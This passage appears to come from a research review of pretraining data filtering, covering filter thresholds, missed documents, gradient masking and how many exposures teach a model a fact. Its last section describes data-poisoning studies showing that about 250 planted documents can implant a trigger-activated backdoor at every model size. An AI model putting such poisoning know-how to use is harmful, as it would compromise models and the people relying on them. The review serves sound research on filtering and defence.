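A stricter threshold also removes documents that the classifier is less sure about, so the target makes up a smaller share of each further cut. Glarou and Jaggi measured their document classifier's recall and precision for the top-scoring 5% of tokens, which they used for a separate purpose, and for the 20% cut. At the threshold with the best F1 (0.78), recall was 85%, which implies a precision of about 72%. That threshold removes about 11% of tokens, an estimate that assumes medical documents are of average length.

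| Tokens removed | Recall | Precision | Medical documents left in | Medical share of the latest cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% | 94% | 49% | 94% |
| About 11% | 85% | 72% | 15% | About 53% |
| 20% | 99% | 45% | 1% | About 14% |

The last step reduces the leftover medical documents from 15% to 1%, a fifteenfold cut in the dose, but its precision is low because six of every seven documents it removes are harmless. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from the 15%, and Glarou and Jaggi trained no model at the middle threshold.

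Rathi and Radford's sweep extends further in both directions. If about a tenth of the corpus is medical, as both teams' figures roughly suggest, then removing 3% of tokens can catch at most 30% of the medical text. When 50% of tokens are removed, at most 20% of those removed can be medical. Their strictest filters raised medical loss further, but also raised loss on other subjects.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), contains a newer sweep with clearer numbers. Protein language models train on chains of amino acids instead of words, and learn to fill in hidden amino acids. The filter targeted viral proteins and needed no classifier, because public databases already record which organism a protein comes from. The team made the filter stricter by widening the target, from only proteins of viruses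 that infect humans (0.11% of the entries) to all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms (4.8%).

In models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries but raised the loss by 0.161 nats, only 1.6 times as much. Under the widest filter, loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's at every model size. O'Brien and colleagues' extra weak filter fits the same pattern. It had more than half of the blocklist's effect but removed far less.

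The filters mainly harmed predictions for the virus families they had removed, and much of the total effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. In a model with 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the harm from removing all viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The wider filters added little to the average harm, partly because they removed families that the models had never predicted well. A developer worried about one of those families would still need a wider filter. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test the two narrower filters at 3 billion parameters, so the curve for their largest models has only two filtered points.

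Measuring the effect on a different scale can reverse which cuts appear to matter most. Rathi and Radford also varied how far into training their token masking began. When it began 40% of the way through, the compute slowdown was about a tenth of what it was with masking from the start. If medical text is spread evenly through training, the model had already read 40% of it by then. Much of the benefit measured this way seems to depend on removing the last remaining target text, whereas in the protein sweep the first cut had the largest effect.

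Part of the difference arises because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so each equal step in loss corresponds to multiplying compute. A curve that flattens when plotted as loss can therefore keep climbing steeply when plotted as slowdown. A statement that stricter filtering has "diminishing returns" is incomplete without the measure used.

Too few thresholds have been tested on language models to show where stricter filtering stops helping. Glarou and Jaggi tried four token thresholds, removing 9.2%, 15%, 20% and 50% of tokens, but only at 113 million parameters and with one retraining run per threshold. Chen and colleagues' curves mix real differences with noise of several points. The curves are plotted against either a classifier score or the share of text removed. None of these teams counted the target documents left in its corpus, so the curves relate a model's knowledge to how much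 the filter removed, not to the dose that remained.

### What sweeps for data quality add

Developers filter text more often to improve a model than to keep knowledge out of it, and sweeps of quality filters reveal problems that also affect knowledge filters. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied the usual method, in which a classifier learns to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text and the developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller fractions. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. Loss on the good documents usually fell at first and then rose again, and for some sets of good documents it was higher with the strictest filters than with no filtering.

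The team then divided one set of good documents into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The U-shaped average combined these opposite trends. A medical filter could likewise remove nearly everything on surgery but miss much of pharmacology, and average medical loss would not show the difference. In the protein results, most of the damage was in one family, which suggests that such uneven effects can occur in practice.

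The best threshold can also depend on how long a model trains. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions that kept 2.1% to 50.4% of it. With little compute, the unfiltered pool produced the worst models. But after enough passes through the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions.

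Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, found a similar reversal when they added medical text to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Web pages rewritten by a language model helped more in short training runs, but pages selected by a classifier helped more in longer ones, so anyone relying on a single short run would have chosen the wrong source.

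Both studies measure how much useful text helps a model, so neither shows that a medical filter would weaken with more training. They do show that rankings from one amount of compute may not hold at another. Rathi and Radford compared document and token thresholds at a single model size, so a developer who used their best threshold for a much larger model would be relying on an untested assumption.

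## What happens to the documents a filter misses

A filter's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much target text it misses, because nearly all of a web corpus is harmless. If 1% of documents are target documents, a filter that removes nothing is 99% accurate. If a filter misses 2% of those target documents instead of 1%, twice as many remain in the corpus, but accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

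Wrongly removing a page on cell division has little effect on the model, because many other pages cover the subject. But when a filter misses a target document, the corpus has few others like it, so that document may be the model's only source for the information it contains.

Even a good classifier can miss many documents. Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier scores a random medical document above a random harmless one 98% of the time, but the best-F1 threshold would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus, compared with 1% for the 20% cut they chose instead. Their largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens. If about 9% of documents are medical, as their test figures imply, and those are of average length, the best-F1 threshold would have left roughly 315 million medical tokens in that model's training data, and the 20% cut about 23 million.

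### Random and systematic misses

Two filters with the same recall can leave very different text behind. If a medical filter misses 5% of documents at random, the training data keeps a little text from every subfield. If another filter misses only dentistry, and dentistry makes up 5% of medical documents, its recall is also 95%, but a model trained on the result can learn as much dentistry as an unfiltered model. Systematic misses like this can also leave in a whole genre, such as forum posts, that the classifier never learned to recognise.

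Recall varies between medical topics. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts medical web pages by topic. It recognised 75% of pages on training health workers but only 54% of those containing clinical guidelines. A filter that removes all medical pages might do better, since it would still remove a guideline that this classifier filed under another medical topic.

Systematic misses are hard to count. *DEMUN* (2026), which describes a search for sheet music among millions of scanned library pages, includes one attempt. The team retrained their first-stage filter with different random seeds and found that the new versions missed 1–2% of 1,507 known pages of music. This measures only the random part of the error. The known pages all came from images that the original filter had flagged, so the test could not include a kind of notation that every version misses.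 The team had to rely on experts who knew the collections to rule out a much higher miss rate.

Text filters have the same problem. Glarou and Jaggi measured recall against labels from a language model, which reached an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents they had labelled by hand. If the language model doesn't recognise a document as medical, the document can't count as a miss. Their classifier also sorted the web documents used for testing as medical or general. If the classifier overlooked a subfield, a model that learned the subfield would appear to have better general knowledge. They acknowledge that training and test data may share blind spots, and also tested on PubMed articles and medical exams, which don't depend on the classifier.

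A larger classifier won't necessarily make up for gaps in its training labels. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying whole documents.

### Flipping labels at random

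Rathi and Radford also measured how much random errors weaken a filter. They took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one with probability r, so that some medical tokens became harmless and some harmless ones became medical. Let a be the classifier's accuracy before any flipping. A final label is correct if the classifier was right and the label stayed as it was, which has probability a(1 − r), or if the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it, which has probability r(1 − a). This gives:

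Error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so its error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped. Flipping a tenth of its labels raises the error rate to 1 − (0.89 × 0.9) − (0.11 × 0.1) = 18.8%.

At each noise level, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters and calculated the compute slowdown on medical text. The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. Going from 11% to 22% therefore weakens the filter by the same factor as going from 22% to 44%, with half as many additional errors. The first errors weaken the filter most, and further errors make little difference once the labels are poor.

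Most of the added errors were probably harmless tokens that the filter wrongly removed. In Glarou and Jaggi's version of the token classifier, the best-F1 threshold marks 9.2% of tokens as medical. Flipping a tenth of those labels would put about 0.9% of the corpus back into training, while flipping a tenth of the other labels would remove another 9.1%. Removing harmless text doesn't teach a model medicine, so most of the lost slowdown must come from the 0.9% that was put back.

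The curve has no points below 11% error, where a developer of a strict filter would most like to know its shape. It can't follow a power law down to zero error, because that would imply an infinite slowdown, and a model can learn some medicine from nonmedical text. The experiment also covers only random misses, since every medical token was equally likely to return.

### Lowering the threshold to catch more

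Rathi and Radford propose making up for poor labels with a stricter threshold, which raises recall but lowers precision. They argue that a very aggressive filter can remove nearly all of the target domain and most, but not all, of everything else. A large enough model could then learn the other subjects from what is left.

To test this, they trained models of up to 521 million parameters at several thresholds, leaving the marked tokens out of the loss. As the models grew, stricter filtering brought them closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low loss on other text. But it again raised the loss on retained subjects, and a developer would need a larger model and more compute to compensate.

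The experiment supports the remedy only indirectly, because it tested different thresholds only on the best classifier, not on one with flipped labels. A stricter threshold recovers missed text only if that text scored higher than most harmless text, and text missed because of random flips may not have, since the flips are unrelated to the score. A stricter threshold also wouldn't help much with a classifier that can't tell dentistry from gardening, since it would have to remove the gardening pages too. The remedy also relies on large models learning a lot from little text, but such models might also learn more from the leftover medical text.

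### Leaving a known amount of Spanish in the corpus

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set the amount of leftover target text themselves in *Beyond Data Filtering*, whereas nobody knew the exact amount in the medical experiments. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, which has 466 million tokens in English. Claude 3 Haiku translated every story into Spanish, adding 718 million tokens. Spanish was the target domain and English the retained domain. They then trained models of 64 million parameters on all the English and whatever share of the Spanish a hypothetical filter would have missed.

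| Share of Spanish missed | Spanish tokens left | Spanish share of the filtered corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 7.2 million | 1.5% |
| 20% | 144 million | 24% |
| 40% | 287 million | 38% |
| 100% (no filter) | 718 million | 61% |

Shilov and colleagues plot the Spanish losses without listing their values, but the plot clearly shows that loss was highest when the filter missed nothing and dropped quickly once a few stories got through. A filter that caught 99% of the Spanish was clearly worse than a perfect one. This agrees with the label-flipping result that the first misses do the most damage, and here the curve extends to zero missed stories.

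Spanish may be unusually easy to learn from leftovers. Children's stories use the same common words and grammar over and over, so a random 1% of them covers much of the language. But a model can't learn knowledge that appears in only a few documents if the 1% sample leaves those documents out.

### Training methods that tolerate misses

Shilov and colleagues ran these experiments to compare filtering with selective gradient masking, which keeps labelled target text in training but confines what the model learns from it. Labelled Spanish stories could change only a reserved part of the network, about 3% of the units in each layer, which the team set to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories could change any part of the network, as could those a filter missed.

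The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. They expected the part of the network reserved for the target domain to absorb much of the unlabelled target text, because once that part predicts the domain well, an unlabelled document leaves little error for the rest of the network to correct. They tested this on a model of 28 million parameters, with stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as the target. These stories made up 20% of the data, and the researchers left varying shares of them unlabelled. With complete labels, filtering held up best when they retrained the models on 64 target stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing raised target loss more than filtering did, both before and after retraining, but it made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

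Shilov and colleagues then measured the absorption. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish to get a curve of Spanish loss against dose. From this curve, they read off the dose that would give an ordinary model the same loss as a model trained with gradient masking. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, 144 million tokens had the effect of only 965,000. They call the ratio of the second figure to the first leakage, and here it is 0.7%.

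For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, since every missed token counts in full. To match the result with gradient masking, a filter could miss only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens, a recall of about 99.87%. With gradient masking, leakage in the 64-million-parameter models stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which went down to 8 million parameters.

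The team also varied both kinds of labelling error together. Filtering matched gradient masking on Spanish loss only when recall was perfect, and it fell furthest behind when recall was between 40% and 80%. Gradient masking had a higher loss on English across most of the range, and the gap was largest when the labels were good. Filtering may therefore still be the better choice for a developer with a very accurate classifier. The unlabelled stories were a random sample, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reserved part would also absorb a subfield that the classifier missed entirely.

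Glarou and Jaggi leave the same question open for their own method. They filter the corpus and, at intervals during pretraining, train the model to become worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents. This training doesn't include the documents the filter missed, so it can counteract them only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses. The effect did spread to medical exam questions. In the 521-million-parameter model, answer loss was 4.79 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 higher for filtering alone.

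*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to gradient masking that puts each category of dangerous knowledge in its own module, which a developer can switch off. The paper reports that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one such model approximates several models that were each trained on data with a different category filtered out. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or modules to separate.

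### Biology in articles about other subjects

Shilov and colleagues studied a mild case of such entanglement, with biology as the target, using models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They took their labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier and gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. An article about an infection might therefore count as medicine even if half of it describes a bacterium. The misses are systematic because the leftover biology is concentrated in neighbouring subjects.

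The weaker of the two filters removed only articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The stricter one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered model. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach each filtered model's loss. Negative values mean the filtered model did better.

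| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A figure of 95% means that an unfiltered model needs only a twentieth of the compute, a compute slowdown of 20. Removing the three neighbouring subjects raised the slowdown on biology only from about 20 to 25, but raised it on those subjects themselves from about 1.1 to 3. The strict filter also added little protection when the team retrained the models on biology, since catching up with the unfiltered model took 92 million biology tokens instead of 85 million.

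These results suggest that the models learned little from the biology left in neighbouring articles, but the test may understate how much they learned. It used articles that the topic classifier had labelled as biology, which probably contain little of the biology that Wikipedia covers under medicine. A model trained with the weak filter could know a good deal about how bacteria cause disease without scoring much better.

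The 99% for gradient masking is less certain than the other figures. The team converted losses into compute by fitting a curve to four unfiltered models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute. The 99% figure is extrapolated beyond that range. But the ranking on biology doesn't depend on the conversion, because gradient masking also gave the highest loss. When the team repeated the experiment with military articles as the target and history, biography and transport as the neighbouring subjects, gradient masking again gave a better trade-off than either filter.

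## How many exposures teach a model a fact

The documents a filter misses contain many facts, and each fact may appear in only a few of them. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how many times the fact appears during training and how far apart those appearances are. Researchers call each appearance an exposure.

### Small gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked fact learning step by step. They resumed training partly trained OLMo models, whose original data is public, and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training data. Forty passages appeared once, 40 as ten identical copies, and 40 in ten different wordings. Repeats came 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens.

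The team then tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of each test sentence. Some sentences were copied from a passage, others reworded one, and others required the model to combine several statements. Each exposure raised the probability within a few steps, most for copied sentences and least for those that combined statements. The gain then faded as the model trained on other text. Knowledge accumulated only when the next exposure came before the previous gain disappeared.

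The fading was fast at first and then slowed. Let R be the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak. Between steps t₁ and t₂, it changes by about:

ΔR = −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For a model with 7 billion parameters partway through training, a, the share of the original gain lost with each tenfold increase in steps, was 0.25 for exact sentences it had read as identical copies. The model lost a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000.

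If extended, this line reaches zero roughly 100 billion tokens after the last exposure, when nothing remains. Chang and colleagues infer that a model will never build up knowledge of a fact whose exposures are further apart than some limit like this, however long it trains. If the limit were 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 500 billion would not build up knowledge of facts with fewer than about five evenly spaced exposures.

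That estimate is rough. The team followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, so they had to extrapolate far beyond their data. When they cut the amount of text per training step to a sixteenth, the estimated limit fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. They also measured probabilities, not whether the model could produce the answer.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, observed forgetting over a longer stretch of training. They inserted texts into the training data of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The finished models had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but they memorised texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. A target document left in the final phase of training therefore probably matters more than one near the start.

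### Early counts of documents and bits

Before researchers inserted facts into training data, they counted how often facts already appeared there. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

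People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested for cause by deleting every matching document for a sample of questions and training a new model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents and hardly changed on those with few, most of which the original model had already got wrong.

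Their counts overstate the dose. Of the 300 matching documents the team read, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that searching for exact sentences gives only a minimum count, because it misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the counting problem by training models entirely on invented biographies. They measured storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

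These are averages over everything a model learned, so they don't mean that a single fact needs 100 exposures. They suggest that a filtered model has plenty of room for whatever the filter missed. A person's details in these biographies amounted to about 48 bits, or eight bits per fact. At 2 bits per parameter, a million such facts would fill only 4 million parameters.

Later estimates put capacity higher. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, and estimated capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. The number of exposures needed to fill that capacity is less settled. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes an experiment on facts from the database Wikidata in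 which recall kept improving up to 1,000 passes through the data.

The bigger change since then has been mixing the facts with ordinary text, as in a real corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, models stored only a twentieth as much from 100 exposures as they did without that text. Even 1,000 exposures did not quite make up the difference.

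### Controlled counts in web text

The newest counts come from Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They added biographies of 20,000 invented people to educational web text, for a total of 1 billion tokens, and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Their models, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100.

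That test was easy because each prompt reused a sentence pattern from training and only the first token of the answer had to be right. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested models with 360 million parameters on new multiple-choice questions about 2,048 invented facts, which had appeared in varied training documents. Accuracy was around chance for facts absent from training and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further exposure added less than the one before.

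Gaber and colleagues also measured how much an exposure in one language helps a model answer in another. Between English and Arabic, it helped only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question, so 1,000 Arabic documents would help with English answers about as much as nine English ones. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. A filter that works only in English might therefore leave less usable knowledge for English speakers than the number of remaining documents suggests, but anyone could still get at that knowledge by asking in Arabic.

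Lu and Zhang mainly studied lower-precision arithmetic. They found that training with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit raised the loss on web text by only 2%, but the model needed 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Average loss depends mostly on common content, so it rises very little when a model fails to learn rare facts. This is another reason why loss on medical papers can be a poor guide to medical knowledge.

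Wei and colleagues worked at a much larger scale. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts between 0 and 256 times. The insertions totalled 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every test.

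The number of copies needed also depended on the test. One test used the 1-billion-parameter model's predictions to tell the biographies it had read from ones it had not, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After 500 billion tokens, the best of four methods gave these scores:

| Copies of each biography | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

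Such a trace is weaker than usable knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could supply a missing detail almost every time after 16 copies, but only if the prompt contained the biography up to that point. It did much worse when given just the person's name.

### Facts that never take hold

More exposures don't always help. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) mixed invented biographies with web text in different proportions. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people had near-zero accuracy at shares up to 30%, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

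Longer training did not make up for a low share. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still scored near zero after 512 billion tokens, when it had been trained on text about each person roughly 3,000 times. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as much training as the trend from higher shares predicted.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump through limited capacity. Training divides a model's storage between the biographies and general web text according to which use lowers the average loss more. Storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Extra storage for web text helps less and less as the model grows, because the model has already captured the most useful patterns.

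If loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A × M^(−α), then one more bit lowers it by about Aα × M^(−α−1). A fact is worth storing only when its frequency f exceeds a threshold of the same form:

f(threshold) ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The team measured α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In experiments that varied how often biographies appeared, the exponent was 1.15, so doubling the model's size lowered the threshold frequency by a little more than half.

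Chang and colleagues attribute the threshold to forgetting, which should depend on the gap between exposures, whereas Gu and colleagues derive it by assuming a fully trained model that makes the best use of its capacity. Both explanations predict that a model will never learn a fact that appears below some frequency, and neither experiment distinguishes between them.

Frequency also helps reconcile Gu and colleagues' results with those of Lu and Zhang, whose even smaller models learned from far fewer exposures. A person who appeared 50 times during Lu and Zhang's training came up once every 20 million tokens, compared with once every 170 million for the people in the 512-billion-token run. An exposure count is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the training run.

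Removing some people from the training text could let a model learn facts about the others that it would otherwise miss. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the text fixed but reduced the number of people, so that each one appeared more often. When they kept 25% of the 1.28 million people, the 410-million-parameter model learned 23.5% of all the facts, which was nearly every fact about the people who remained. It learned 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the people, but almost nothing when they kept 62.5%.

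This is another reason systematic misses are worse than random ones. A filter that misses documents at random still makes every fact in the target domain rarer and could push most of them below the threshold, but a filter that misses a subfield leaves that subfield's facts about as frequent as before.

The biographies all have the same format, and in the main experiments every person appeared equally often, so their facts crossed the threshold together. Facts in a real subject vary in frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect the overall transition to look less abrupt, even if each fact still has a threshold.

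### Copies and paraphrases

A model that reads the same biography many times can learn to predict a birth date from the exact words before it, without connecting the date to the person. It may then fail when a question uses other words. If the wording and order change each time, the person's name is the only dependable clue, so the model has to learn to connect the date to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li, citing their earlier experiments, report that models trained on text without this variety could recite its facts but could almost never use them to answer questions.

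Results are less clear-cut when the facts are mixed with web text. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. When the prompt gave everything except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right option 89% of the time if trained on paraphrases and 100% if trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, paraphrases worked better at high repetition counts. But the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce the details in its own words, so the benefit may require a large enough model.

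Chang and colleagues found that identical copies gave larger gains than paraphrases at first, even on reworded sentences, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the experiment, the two did about equally well. Ten exposures may be too few for the difference to show.

The same contrast appears when a model learns new facts after pretraining. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement with training on varied examples. After training on a repeated statement, models often gave roughly the right answer but not the exact one, and lenient marking raised their scores by 26 to 28 percentage points.

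Developers usually remove duplicates from web text, so several leftover documents about one fact are more likely to be separate accounts than copies. The model therefore learns more from each one than experiments with identical copies would suggest.

### Why a skill or a field is different

A model can improve at a skill even when no example repeats. Gu and colleagues tested this with questions about the slope of a line through two points, using new coordinates each time. The model could not rely on remembered answers, so it had to learn the procedure, and every example gave it practice. Accuracy again jumped once the examples were frequent enough or the model was large enough. Similarly, documents planted to teach a model one particular behaviour all train that behaviour, even if no document repeats.

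A model that sees a few examples may learn only those examples. Wei and colleagues inserted questions and answers from several standard tests into the training data. One copy raised accuracy on some of the inserted questions, but the models generally did no better on unseen questions from the same tests, and they did worse on unseen questions from one test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

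Learning a field such as medicine involves both general skills and specific facts. Nearly every leftover medical document gives the model practice with common terms and typical reasoning, but only a few mention any particular drug interaction. A filter could therefore leave a model able to use medical language but unable to recall most specialised facts. The Spanish stories of Shilov and colleagues mostly involve general learning.

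Removing the other documents in a field may also make the facts in the leftover ones harder to learn. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied models that continued pretraining on updated facts. The models briefly improved on facts about people and places that had been common in their earlier training, but made little or no progress on rare ones. If pretraining from scratch works similarly, a model would learn less from an isolated leftover document about a virus than from the same document in an unfiltered corpus.

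### Exposures per fact in a filtered corpus

The average number of exposures per fact follows from the residual count:

Mean exposures = residual count × facts per document / number of distinct facts

In the earlier example of 410 million documents with 1% on target, suppose each target document states ten facts and the field contains 1 million distinct facts. Both numbers are illustrative, because nobody has counted them for a real target domain.

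A few facts appear in many documents and most appear in hardly any, which an average doesn't show. A simple way to model this is to assume that the second most common fact appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The last column uses this assumption to count the facts that still get at least ten exposures, about the number at which Lu and Zhang's small models began to recall facts.

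| Recall | Residual count | Mean exposures per fact | Facts with at least 10 exposures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 4.1 million | 41 | 285,000 |
| 85% | 615,000 | 6.2 | 43,000 |
| 90% | 410,000 | 4.1 | 28,000 |
| 98% | 82,000 | 0.8 | 5,700 |

At 98% recall, facts appear less than once on average, but thousands of the field's most widely repeated facts still appear ten times or more. If a model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact instead of ten, about 570 facts remain above that threshold. The choice of threshold matters because ten exposures in a corpus of 500 billion tokens would be 50 billion tokens apart, much further than in Lu and Zhang's runs.

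The calculation relies on several further assumptions:

- The filter misses documents at random, not by subfield.
- The model reads the corpus once, with the leftovers spread evenly. Extra passes add exposures, and leftovers near the end of training have more effect.
- Every statement of a fact counts equally. Identical copies and documents in another language would count for less when someone asks a new question in English.
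- Facts appear only in documents mainly about the target domain, not in short mentions elsewhere.

The number of distinct facts matters as much as recall. With 100,000 facts instead of 1 million, the mean at 98% recall rises to 8.2, which is higher than the mean for 1 million facts at 85% recall. If a narrow subject and a broad one start with the same number of documents, a filter with the same recall on both could therefore leave the narrow one much easier to learn.

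## How few documents change a model's behaviour

Leftover documents can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. The closest controlled evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a model's training data to give it an unwanted behaviour. Researchers in these experiments know exactly how many documents they planted, whereas nobody has counted the documents a real filter missed. Most of these experiments create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

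Early studies usually stated the dose as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, models still produced gibberish in response to a trigger after alignment training, although planted text had made up only 0.001% of their pretraining tokens. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the corpus, an attacker must plant proportionally more documents in a larger corpus, and a filter with a given recall would protect large and small corpora equally well.

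### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given compute budget. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a rare cue. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much data, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

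The measure of success was how much the cue raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 already means visibly garbled text. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model learned the behaviour even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

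Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its published charts show that the 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after reading about 150 to 250 planted documents, and the two largest sizes after about 100 to 125. The number needed is therefore nearly constant, though larger models seem to need somewhat fewer documents. The failed dose of 100 may have been just slightly too small for the larger models.

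In the main series, model size and training data grew together, so the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples could have offset the dilution of the planted documents. The runs with half and double the data partly test this possibility. Across that fourfold range, the 600-million-parameter model changed at about the same number of planted documents. If the change depended on the documents' frequency, as in Gu and colleagues' threshold for facts, the number needed should have risen about fourfold. But no model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, and the 6-trillion-token mix that Ettinger and colleagues describe is 23 times as large as the biggest dataset in these experiments.

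### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a cue, by resuming the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of planted documents from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many planted documents the model had read, but also on how closely they were packed together. Models adjust their weights once per batch of training data. When planted documents filled entire batches of 1,024, the model needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 documents. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates, so when many planted documents are packed into one update, most of them add little. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a filter's leftovers would be spread out and each would have more effect.

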